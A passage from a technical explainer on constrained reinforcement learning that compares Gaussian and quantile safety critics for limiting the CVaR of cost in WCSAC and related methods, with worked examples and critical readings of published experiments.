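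$$V^c(s,a) = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q^c(s',a')] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[V^c(s',a')] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[Q^c(s',a')^2] - Q^c(s,a)^2$$

If the current cost c depends only on s and a, most of these terms cancel:

$$V^c(s,a) = \gamma^2\left(\mathbb{E}[V^c(s',a')] + \mathrm{Var}[Q^c(s',a')]\right)$$

The first term is the randomness still to come after the next step, and the second is the difference between good and bad next states. At the gap, nothing is random once the robot is through or stuck, so the first term is zero. The second term is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900, which makes the standard deviation 30.

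The training loss is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the predicted Gaussian and the target. With bars for the target values, and for a single cost, it reduces to:

$$\left(\bar{Q} - Q^c\right)^2 + \left(\sqrt{\bar{V}} - \sqrt{V^c}\right)^2$$

A Gaussian's CVaR has a closed form, so the algorithm can compute it cheaply at every update:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q^c(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V^c(s,a)}$$

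Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The fraction depends only on α and sets how many standard deviations to add to the mean:

| α | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations added | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.75 |

Tang and colleagues print the multiplier as φ(α)/Φ(α), notation that could mislead anyone implementing the method. Taken literally, it gives 0.74 at α = 0.1 and stays below 0.80 however small α becomes.

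### Where the Gaussian critic goes wrong

At the gap, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the Gaussian formula gives 10 + 1.75 × 30, or about 63. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. If the accident had a cost of 35 instead, the formula would give 22, within a budget of 25, even though the worst tenth of outcomes would average 35. The fitted curve also assigns 37% probability to costs below zero, which are impossible.

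The Gaussian critic can also overestimate. At α = 0.5, it gives 34 for the gap, but the true value is 20. When cost has only two possible values and α is 0.1, the formula underestimates if the higher value has a probability between roughly 4% and 24%, and overestimates otherwise. That range is awkward because it covers accidents that are uncommon but not very rare. A multiplier of 3 at α = 0.1 would be safe for any distribution with the same mean and variance, but it is too cautious when costs are Gaussian.

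All of this assumes that the critic has learned the right mean and variance, but it learns from single sampled steps, and the loss then introduces a further error. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* that minimising a Wasserstein distance on random samples does not, in general, minimise the true distance.

A variance critic can greatly underestimate risk when its loss compares standard deviations. If a robot has a 10% chance of getting stuck at a cost of 100, and otherwise incurs no cost, its expected cost is 10. When the sampled next state is safe, the variance target is 0² − 10² = −100, which an implementation has to raise to zero. When the robot gets stuck, the target is 100² − 10² = 9,900, a standard deviation of 99.5. The critic settles on the average of the two standard deviations, 0.1 × 99.5, or about 10.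 The correct value is 30, so the estimated CVaR is 27 instead of 63.

### Quantile regression

A *quantile critic* avoids both problems by learning the distribution's quantiles directly. The τ-quantile is the cost that a fraction τ of outcomes does not exceed. To learn it, training uses a lopsided loss. If u is the observed cost minus the current estimate, the loss is:

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\left(\tau - \mathbb{1}\{u<0\}\right)$$

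The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{u<0\}$ is 1 if the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise, so the loss per unit of error is τ for an estimate that is too low and 1 − τ for one that is too high. At τ = 0.95, an estimate that is too low has 19 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount.

For an estimate θ between 0 and 100 at the gap, the average loss at τ = 0.95 is:

$$0.1 \times 0.95 \times (100-\theta) + 0.9 \times 0.05 \times \theta = 9.5 - 0.05\,\theta$$

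This sum falls as θ rises, so training pushes the estimate up to 100, the correct quantile. At τ = 0.85 the sum is 8.5 + 0.05θ, which rises with θ, so training pushes the estimate down to 0, again the correct quantile. The algorithm needs only sampled costs, which give unbiased gradients.

Dabney and colleagues used a network with N outputs, one for each of N evenly spaced quantiles. With ten outputs, at τ = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, an ideal critic for the gap would learn nine zeros and one 100. Dabney and colleagues also proved that the distributional Bellman update still converges for a fixed policy when each step keeps only these N quantiles.

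They also changed the loss near zero. The slope of $\rho_\tau$ is just as steep for tiny errors as for large ones, which they suspected would hamper the training of neural networks. The *quantile Huber loss* replaces the sharp corner with a parabola for errors smaller than a threshold κ:

$$\rho^\kappa_\tau(u) = \left|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{u<0\}\right|\,\frac{L_\kappa(u)}{\kappa}, \qquad L_\kappa(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 u^2 & \text{if } |u| \le \kappa \\ \kappa\left(|u| - \tfrac12\kappa\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

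### Implicit quantile networks

A fixed set of outputs limits how finely the critic can describe the tail. With 32 quantiles, the highest is at τ = 0.984, and only three lie above 0.9. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made τ an input to the network instead. The network can then return the quantile for any τ, and its precision depends on its size and training. Yang and colleagues use such a network as WCSAC's second type of safety critic. Write $C_\tau(s,a)$ for its output. One training step goes as follows:

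1. Draw a stored step (s, a, c, s′) from the replay buffer and let the current policy choose the next action a′.
2. Draw N random fractions τ_i and N′ random fractions τ′_j, all uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the quantiles $C_{\tau_i}(s,a)$ with the critic, and the quantiles $C_{\tau'_j}(s',a')$ with its slowly moving copy. Since the fractions τ′_j are uniform, the second set is a random sample from the predicted distribution of cost after the next step.
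4. Compute the error for every pair:

$$\delta_{ij} = c + \gamma\, C_{\tau'_j}(s',a') - C_{\tau_i}(s,a)$$

5. Adjust the critic to reduce the quantile Huber loss of these errors, using the weight τ_i for each.

To estimate CVaR, the algorithm draws K fractions from the top of the range only, between 1 − α and 1, and averages the critic's answers:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_{\tilde\tau_k}(s,a), \qquad \tilde\tau_k \sim U(1-\alpha,\,1)$$

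Training still has to cover all quantile levels from 0 to 1, because the low quantiles of one state can belong to the upper tail of an earlier state. If the robot gets stuck, for example, even the lowest quantiles of its future cost are high, and they belong to the upper tail of the state before the gap.

Dabney and colleagues introduced the idea of choosing a risk measure by choosing which quantile fractions to draw, and applied it to Atari game scores. In *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Weng (2021) applied implicit quantile networks to cost limits, including CVaR limits, in an algorithm derived from PPO.

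### The SpyGame experiment

Yang and colleagues built a toy problem, SpyGame, to compare the two critics on costs whose distribution they could control. An agency sends a spy on a series of missions, and the spy chooses a risk level a between 0 and 1 for each one. Riskier missions tend to yield more information, which is the reward, and leave more traces, which are the cost. The cost of each mission is a random number between 0.5a and 1.5a.

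In the first version every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is a sum of many independent amounts and is close to Gaussian. In the second version the game ends after five missions unless the average reward so far exceeds 0.15. Some spies retire early with hardly any cost and the others continue, so the cost distribution has two peaks. The budget was 25 in the first version and 15 in the second. Each algorithm trained for 30,000 steps with small networks, and each final policy then played 10,000 episodes.

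With α = 1, which limits the mean cost, the two critics gave almost the same results in both versions. With α = 0.1 in the one-peak version, both policies met the limit, and the one trained with the quantile critic used more of the budget. In the two-peak version, policies trained with the Gaussian critic were safe for α between 0.7 and 1, but became steadily less safe below 0.7 and broke the limit at α = 0.1. Policies trained with the quantile critic were safe at every α tested, though they left more of the budget unused as α fell.

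Yang and colleagues explain the failure by noting that a Gaussian can underestimate the CVaR of costs with two peaks. The rules of the game make this explanation doubtful. Even a spy who always chooses a = 0 has only a 22.5% chance of failing the check after five missions, and bolder spies fail it less often. The high-cost peak therefore contains most of the episodes, and in that case a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance overestimates the tail. If a fifth of spies had a cost near 0 and the rest had a cost of 15, the mean would be 12 and the standard deviation 6. The Gaussian estimate at α = 0.1 would then be 22.5, against a true value of 15, and the policy would be too cautious.

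Something else must have contributed, most likely an error in the Gaussian critic's learned mean or variance. The experiment is still good evidence that the quantile critic was more reliable on this problem, but it is weaker evidence of why.

### Errors in the quantile critic

One weakness of quantile critics is that the Huber loss can bias the learned distribution, especially at larger κ, as Yang and colleagues warn. The size of the bias depends on how large κ is relative to the costs. Suppose the discounted cost-to-go is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, and κ is 1, as in Yang and colleagues' robot experiments. Every error then falls in the quadratic part of the loss, so the loss becomes an asymmetric squared error. At τ = 0.95, it is minimized at 0.68, although the true quantile is 1. The CVaR estimate at α = 0.1 is 0.70 instead of 1.

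The same κ hardly matters for costs of 0 and 100, but a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps in Safety Gym corresponds to a discounted cost-to-go of about 2.5, so the bias may not be negligible there. Yang and colleagues left the size of this bias to future research.

The value that minimizes a lopsided squared error is an *expectile*. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) shows that an algorithm can underestimate the spread of outcomes if it learns expectiles and then treats them as sampled outcomes in the next Bellman update. In a chain of states with a two-peaked reward at the end, the predicted spread shrank with each step back from the end until it reached zero. The paper's remedy is *imputation*, in which the algorithm constructs a set of outcomes that has the learned expectiles before each update and uses those outcomes as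 the target. With this step, the critic stayed accurate along the whole chain.

Rowland and colleagues also proved that, within a broad class of statistics, Bellman updates can learn moments exactly, such as the mean and the mean square, but not quantiles. A quantile critic therefore describes the tail only approximately, while a Gaussian critic stores two numbers that it could in principle learn exactly but that don't determine the tail. According to *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), a method by Jullien and colleagues from the same year learns quantiles and expectiles together, and converges to the true distribution as the number of each goes to infinity.

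Too little data is a more basic problem. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the variance of a quantile estimate at level p from N samples:

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N\,f(q_p)^2}$$

Here $f(q_p)$ is the density of costs at the quantile. The formula divides by the square of this density, which is low in the tail. For exponentially distributed costs, the variance of the estimate at the 99% quantile is 11 times that at the 90% quantile, so it needs 11 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

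### Newer ways to estimate the tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to get more out of few samples. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(\text{excess} \le x) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The generalized Pareto distribution has only two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ that sets how heavy the tail is. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fits it to the tail of a critic's distribution. *EX-DRL* (2024), written for financial hedging, uses ordinary quantiles for the body of the distribution and adds samples from a fitted Pareto tail when it builds the Bellman target.

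Gao and colleagues fit a Pareto curve to the accumulated costs of sampled runs, using only costs above the mean, and limit a high quantile instead of CVaR. In several simulated tasks, the Pareto curve fitted the upper tail better than a Gaussian did. They also derive a lower variance for their estimate than for quantile regression, but the comparison assumes that both methods have the same number of samples, when the tail fit can use only those above the threshold. They partly make up for this by adding reweighted costs from earlier policies. They acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are hardly larger than normal ones. The theory also requires a high threshold, and the mean may not be high enough.

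*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses a different error. An actor trained to lower predicted cost tends to choose actions whose cost the critic has underestimated, and those underestimates then enter the critic's next targets. The method trains several quantile critics, pools and sorts all their predictions, and drops the lowest few. If two critics predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, 0, 0, 30, dropping the lowest two values raises the mean from 5 to 6.7 and the share of costly outcomes from a quarter to a third. The designer has to choose how many values to drop.

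Tetteh and Fleming instead change the training data, drawing a quarter of each batch from the 10% of stored steps with the highest immediate cost so that their 32-quantile critic trains on dangerous steps more often. At α = 0.1, they average the top four quantiles, which represent the worst 12.5% of outcomes rather than the worst 10%.

The choice of optimiser also affects how accurately a critic estimates the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adds random noise to the updates of its reward critics to encourage exploration. It uses a standard optimiser for the cost critic because the same noise there destabilised the quantile regression, which led to inaccurate CVaR estimates and violations of the cost limits.

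In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) use no separate cost critic. They smooth the violation costs in each training batch into a continuous curve, compute the CVaR of that curve, and add a penalty based on it to the main critic's loss. This avoids training an extra network, but the estimate pools costs across the batch, so it doesn't identify which actions are dangerous in which states. The actor needs that information from a safety critic to compare the actions available in its current state.

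## How is the critic attached to soft actor-critic, and what did that achieve?

WCSAC uses the predicted CVaR of future cost where SAC-Lagrangian uses the predicted mean. Yang and colleagues published the method in 2021 with a Gaussian critic and added a version with a quantile critic two years later.

### One update, step by step

Write $\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)$ for the safety critic's estimate of the CVaR of the cost-to-go. It can come from either the Gaussian or the quantile critic. The training cycle is the same as in SAC-Lagrangian, and one update runs as follows:

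1. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps from the buffer. For each stored state, the current policy picks an action, and the safety critic computes $\Gamma_\alpha$ for it.
2. Both reward critics move towards the target $r + \gamma\,(\min_i \bar{Q}^r_i(s',a') - \beta \log \pi(a'|s'))$, where the bars mark the slowly moving copies.
3. The safety critic moves towards the observed cost plus the discounted distribution that it predicts at the next state.
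4. The actor changes to reduce its loss:

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\beta \log \pi(a|s) - Q^r(s,a) + \lambda\,\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)\right]$$

5. The entropy weight β changes as in SAC.
6. The safety weight λ changes to reduce a loss of its own, in which $d_\gamma$ is the budget converted to a discounted limit:

$$J(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,(d_\gamma - \Gamma_\alpha(s,a))\right]$$

7. The slow copies of the critics move a little towards the current ones.

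Replacing $\Gamma_\alpha$ with $Q^c$ in the losses for the actor and the safety weight gives SAC-Lagrangian. Yang and colleagues note that SAC-Lagrangian is a special case of WCSAC, since CVaR at α = 1 is the mean. A quantile critic at α = 1 also limits the mean, but it estimates the mean by averaging quantiles, and in practice this can lead to a very different policy.

Suppose a robot can drive through a gap or take a detour. The gap has a discounted cost-to-go of 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while the detour has no cost but loses 1 unit of reward. The limit on discounted cost is 2.5. SAC-Lagrangian predicts the mean cost of the gap, which is 2 and within the limit, so the safety weight λ falls towards zero and the robot drives through. WCSAC predicts the CVaR at α = 0.1, which is 20, so λ rises. The robot switches to the detour once 20λ exceeds 1, at λ = 0.05. If the actor's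 loss used the mean instead, λ would have to reach 0.5. CVaR therefore makes λ rise sooner and also increases the penalty on the risky action for any given λ.

Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe only if $\Gamma_\alpha$ is within the limit at every step. The algorithm enforces a weaker condition, because it adjusts a single λ using the average over the batch. Suppose the limit is 2.5, and the predicted CVaR is 5 in a third of the states and 1 in the others. The average is about 2.3, so λ falls, although a third of the states are at twice the limit.

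Yang and colleagues usually give λ, the safety weight, a higher learning rate than the networks, because otherwise the policy doesn't become safe quickly enough. They also recommend setting a low minimum for the entropy, or none, because a policy that must keep acting randomly also keeps taking risks.

### Converting the budget

To turn the episode budget into a limit on the discounted cost-to-go, Yang and colleagues assume that the same cost arrives at every step:

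$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{T_{\max}} \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

The first factor is the allowed cost per step, and the second is the discounted number of steps. For a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, this gives the limit of about 2.5 mentioned earlier.

Real costs arrive in bursts. If a robot spends 25 consecutive steps in a hazard zone in the middle of the episode, its discounted cost-to-go is about 0.15 when it is 500 steps from the zone and about 22 when it enters. Neither value is close to 2.5, although the total cost of the episode exactly matches the budget.

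The averaging in the loss for λ corrects most of this when α = 1. One unit of cost raises the cost-to-go by 1 at the step where it occurs, by 0.99 at the step before, and so on, for a total of about 100. Averaged over 1,000 steps, each unit contributes 0.1, so 25 units contribute 2.5 whether or not they occur together. Cost at the start of an episode contributes less because it has few earlier steps to affect. If all 25 units fell in the first 25 steps, the average would be only 0.3, and the algorithm would let the robot go far over budget. Yang and colleagues remark that early costs are uncommon in their tasks.

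For smaller α, this argument fails because tail averages from different states don't add up to the tail average of an episode, and every state gets the full limit again no matter how much of it the robot has already used.

### The first results

Yang and colleagues first tested WCSAC, with its Gaussian critic, on *StaticEnv*, a simple task built with Safety Gym. The Point robot starts at a random position and drives to a fixed goal, with one fixed hazard zone in the environment. The reward includes a penalty of 0.2 per step, and the budget was 15. They trained each algorithm in three runs of 3 million steps each and tested each final policy on 100 episodes.

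| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the budget on average, but the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 141.8, two and a half times the figure for SAC with no safety limit. Those 30 episodes accounted for nearly all of its cost. Five episodes in which the robot stayed in the zone for about 850 steps would be enough to produce that average, and Yang and colleagues saw robots get stuck there early in training. The table doesn't separate the three training runs, so one poor run may account for much of the 141.8.

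At α = 0.1, WCSAC brought the worst tenth down to 14.3, just within the budget. Its return was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lagrangian. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, the difference equals only three or four extra steps on the way to the goal.

At the milder settings, the tail average ended far below its limit of 15, at 4.6 for α = 0.9 and 3.6 for α = 0.5. The result at α = 0.9 is especially odd because the Gaussian formula adds only 0.2 standard deviations to the mean there, yet the mean cost was less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's and the return was twice as high. Such a small change in the limit can hardly explain these differences, and chance may have played a part, since each algorithm was run only three times.

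These results also do not show that a CVaR limit was necessary. At α = 0.1, practically all of WCSAC's remaining cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. For such a policy, a CVaR limit of 15 is equivalent to a limit of 1.5 on the mean. SAC-Lagrangian might have done as well with that lower limit, but Yang and colleagues did not run it.

### Gaussian and quantile critics on harder tasks

The 2023 experiments are larger, with ten training runs per algorithm and 1,000 test episodes. They cover StaticEnv, with the budget lowered to 8, and two standard Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1 (PointGoal) and the harder CarButton1 (CarButton), each with a budget of 25. Each cell below gives the return, the mean cost and the mean cost of the worst half of episodes.

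| Method | StaticEnv (budget 8) | PointGoal (budget 25) | CarButton (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 0.87 / 18.5 / 19.1 | 28.9 / 62.8 / 71.6 | 21.4 / 201.1 / 247.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.76 / 6.3 / 8.9 | 17.8 / 24.5 / 30.1 | 0.5 / 26.2 / 35.1 |
| Gaussian, α = 1 (SAC-Lagrangian) | 0.75 / 8.0 / 13.4 | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 0.66 / 6.2 / 7.3 | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
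| Quantile, α = 1 | 0.46 / 7.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.4 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 0.40 / 5.1 / 7.2 | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.6 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

On StaticEnv, both critics kept the worst half within the budget at α = 0.5. On the harder tasks, the Gaussian critic exceeded even the limit on the mean, by about half on PointGoal and by more than double on CarButton. Only the quantile critic at α = 0.5 kept the worst half within the budget on all three tasks.

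The safer agents had much lower returns. At α = 0.5, the quantile critic had 32% of the return of unconstrained SAC on PointGoal and 3% on CarButton, where the car was safe mainly because it did very little. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian, which has no distributional critic, had about the same mean cost as the quantile critic at α = 1, and a higher return.

The new critic accounted for about four fifths of the improvement in the tail on both tasks, and the CVaR limit accounted for the rest. On PointGoal, replacing the expected-cost critic of SAC-Lagrangian with a quantile critic cut the average of the worst half from 61.2 to 28.7, with α still at 1, where the algorithm does not limit the tail. Lowering α to 0.5 then cut it to 22.6. On CarButton, the same two changes cut it from 80.9 to 32.3 and then to 20.1.

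Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the safety weight λ. With the Gaussian critic, λ quickly settled at a small value on both harder tasks, even though the real cost stayed far above the budget. The critic's prediction had dropped below the budget, so the algorithm treated the policy as safe and stopped improving it. With the quantile critic, λ swung widely at first and then settled as the policy became safe. They hypothesize that quantile regression helps exploration and avoids overfitting.

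The failure also occurred at α = 1, where the algorithm ignores the variance, so the shape of the Gaussian can't be the main problem, and the estimate of the mean must have been too low. The quantile critic may have been safe partly because it overestimated the cost. If the discounted cost-to-go is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the bias from the Huber loss raises the estimated mean from 0.10 to 0.18, and the estimated CVaR at α = 0.5 from 0.20 to 0.33. Overestimates like these would make the robot more careful and lower its return, which fits the results, but nobody has tested this explanation.

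The figures for the worst half of episodes also look suspiciously close to the means. For the quantile critic at α = 0.5 on PointGoal, they imply that the average cost was 19.0 in the better half and 22.6 in the worse half, a small gap given that the layout changes randomly with every episode. On StaticEnv, the 2021 results for unconstrained SAC imply that half of the episodes had almost no cost, whereas the 2023 results imply an average of about 18 for the same half. These results are hard to reconcile for such similar tasks, so the 2023 tail figures deserve less weight than the means.

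Yang and colleagues acknowledge that WCSAC doesn't keep the agent safe during training, because the agent has to learn about danger from experience, and that they have no proof the algorithm converges.

### ORAC: exploring despite the tail limit

A tail limit can also stop an agent from finding the safe solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in *GuardedMaze*, a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always costs 4. The budget is 5 and α is 0.05. A guard is present in 15% of episodes, so the short route costs 4.7 on average. That meets a limit on the mean, but the worst 5% of episodes each cost 20, so only the long route meets the tail limit.

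SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten training runs. WCSAC found the long route in six runs and took neither route in the others. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long route's safety cost early on, then never correcting the estimate because it stopped going there. When a guard was present in 10% of episodes, WCSAC found the long route in only three runs.

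*Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic* (ORAC) keeps WCSAC's training updates and changes only how the agent collects experience. It trains several cost critics and treats their disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. For each quantile, it averages the critics' predictions and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation. Suppose two critics estimate the CVaR of the long route at 4 and 10. Their average of 7 is over the budget, so WCSAC avoids the route. Their standard deviation is 3, so with a multiple of 2, ORAC uses 7 − 6 = 1 and tries the route. Once both critics have learned the true CVaR of 4, they no longer disagree and ORAC subtracts nothing. For reward, ORAC adds a multiple of the disagreement instead.

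Write $\hat{Q}^r$ and $\hat{\Gamma}_\alpha$ for these optimistic estimates. The policy chooses actions from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and ORAC shifts the mean in the direction that looks best:

$$\mu_E = \mu + \delta\,\frac{\Sigma\,g}{\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma\,g}}, \qquad g = \nabla_a\left[\hat{Q}^r(s,a) - \hat{\lambda}\,\hat{\Gamma}_\alpha(s,a)\right]_{a=\mu}$$

The weight $\hat\lambda$ is λ minus the unused part of the limit, $d_\gamma - \hat{\Gamma}_\alpha$, but never below zero. The agent therefore explores mainly for reward where the optimistic cost is well within the limit. The size of the shift, δ, falls from 4 to 0 during training, so the final policy acts without the shift.

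ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the 15% guard and in eight with the 10% guard. In the 15% case, it was more reliable than WCSAC but not faster in the runs that succeeded. McCarthy and colleagues report that ORAC learned faster, averaging 230,000 steps against WCSAC's 308,000, but they count every failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's six successful runs must have averaged about 180,000.

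The gains were smaller on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, which McCarthy and colleagues shortened to 400 steps with a safety limit of 10. The baseline was a modified WCSAC that estimates CVaR with Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula, because the original quantile version exceeded the limit on both tasks at α = 0.5, with tail averages of 14.3 and 25.8. At α = 0.5 on PointGoal1, ORAC and the modified WCSAC both met the limit, with returns of 34.2 and 33.8. On PointButton1 at the same α, ORAC had a lower tail average (9.6 against 11.9) but also a slightly lower return. At α = 0.25 on PointButton1, both exceeded the limit, ORAC by more (12.7 against 11.4). Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

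ORAC's results also depend on its settings. McCarthy and colleagues tried two other values for each of the two optimism multiples on PointButton1, and all four variants exceeded the limit, with tail averages between 10.3 and 14.3.

A third test used CityLearn, a simulator in which the agent heats and cools a building and has to prepare for random power cuts. The cost measures how far the temperature strays from the target, with a budget of 720 over a month and α = 0.05. SAC-Lagrangian's average cost was 773, already over the budget. ORAC and WCSAC kept even the average of their worst 5% of episodes within it, at 703 and 700. ORAC's return of −1,299 was about 8% better than WCSAC's but more than twice as negative as SAC-Lagrangian's −606.

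Optimism about cost leads the agent to explore states where that optimism might be wrong. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC, like WCSAC, doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

### Safe Langevin SAC: a safety weight based on real episodes

A critic that underestimates risk can mislead WCSAC twice, once in the actor's loss and again in the loss for λ. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* removes the second problem by updating λ from the costs of recent complete episodes:

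$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\left(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{recent episode costs}) - d\right)\right)$$

If the tail of the actual episode costs is over budget, λ now keeps rising whatever the critic predicts. The formula uses undiscounted costs, so the budget of 25 doesn't need to be converted to 2.5. The actor still relies on a quantile critic to identify dangerous actions, and a high λ helps little if the critic misjudges them. Recent episodes also come from slightly older policies, so λ responds with a delay.

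The method's other change is to train three pairs of reward critics, take the lower prediction in each pair and average the three results. Random noise in their updates keeps the pairs from becoming identical.

The paper also proves that if the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles is ε, the error in CVaR is at most ε/√α. This bound grows from 1.4ε at α = 0.5 to 3.2ε at α = 0.1, because all of the error could lie in the tail. In principle, a designer could lower the limit by this amount and be sure of meeting the original limit, but ε is unknown in practice, and the experiments don't lower the limit. As evidence that ε is small, the paper cites the critic's low training loss. This is weak evidence because the loss is measured against targets that include the critic's own predictions for the next step.

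The main experiments cover ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25, α = 0.5 and five training runs per algorithm. Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven tasks, including a tie with WCSAC on one, and a higher return than WCSAC on nine. Each cell in this selection gives the return and the mean cost.

| Task | WCSAC | Safe Langevin SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2,846 / 10.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 |
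| Walker2d, speed limit | 2,705 / 29.1 | 3,004 / 5.1 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 2,995 / 7.2 | 5,184 / 0.0 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 18.2 / 16.3 | 13.1 / 2.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 |
| PointGoal1 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 |

A method that outperforms WCSAC doesn't always outperform simpler methods. On Humanoid, SAC-Lagrangian already had a return of 5,142 with a mean cost of 0.25. On PointGoal1, its return of 15.0 was higher than that of either tail method, and its mean cost of 20.0 was within the budget.

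Tetteh and Fleming, who later found large tails on navigation tasks even with quantile critics, point out that these tables give only mean costs. For α = 0.5, the means are still enough to decide most cases, because the worst half can't average more than twice the mean. A mean of 12.5 or less therefore guarantees that the worst half averages 25 or less. Safe Langevin SAC has a mean that low on seven of the ten tasks. On PointGoal1, its worst half could average up to 34, while WCSAC's can't average more than 6.4.

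The paper's ablation experiments compare optimisers, numbers of critics and values of α. Adding noise to the reward critics' updates gave higher returns, and lowering α reduced cost. No ablation compares the new rule for λ with WCSAC's, so the effect of this change is unknown, even though it addresses WCSAC's weakness most directly. In a driving simulator with random traffic, every method stayed above the budget of 0.1 collisions or similar events per episode, though Safe Langevin SAC came closest to meeting it.

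### Several agents under one tail limit

When several agents act together, the danger of one agent's action can depend on what the others do. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Safety Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts WCSAC to this case. During training, a shared reward critic and a shared quantile cost critic evaluate the joint action of all agents. The agents then update their policies one after another, each accounting for the changes earlier agents just made. Each actor's loss has the same three parts as in WCSAC: entropy, reward and λ times the CVaR of the joint cost. After training, every agent acts with its own policy.

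Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each round of updates improves the joint policy and keeps it within the limit, and that the process converges to an equilibrium in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Yang and colleagues had no such proof for a single agent. But the theorems assume exact updates, which neural networks only approximate. They also require the joint risk to decompose into separate risks for each agent, so that the riskiest joint action consists of each agent's individually riskiest action. This condition fails when two robots meet in a corridor, because moving to one side is dangerous only if the other robot moves there too, so neither side is riskier in itself.

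The experiments use six speed-limit tasks in which several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated body. The multi-agent WCSAC achieved higher rewards on all six tasks than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two on-policy methods that constrain the mean cost, and it stayed within the limit throughout. Its average cost was lower than MACPO's on every task, but slightly higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's on three.

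The most informative baseline is the same algorithm with a limit on expected cost instead of CVaR. It also met the limit on every task, but the CVaR version had a lower average cost on four of the six. When Liu and colleagues lowered α from 0.99 to 0.5 and then to 0.01, both cost and reward fell. They measured average episode cost, not its tail, so the comparison shows that the CVaR limit made the agents more cautious, but not that it prevented their worst episodes.

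## Can tail limits be added to PPO and trust-region methods?

WCSAC learns from stored steps, so it depends on a critic to predict the tail of future cost. PPO and the trust-region methods collect a batch of fresh episodes before every update. They can estimate the CVaR of the episode cost under the current policy without a critic, by adding up the cost of each episode and averaging the highest totals.

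### Learning from the worst sampled episodes

To lower this average, the algorithm needs its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters θ. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor showed in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2015) how to estimate it from samples. For an episode τ with cost C(τ), the gradient is:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\,\max(C(\tau)-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha,\,0)\right]$$

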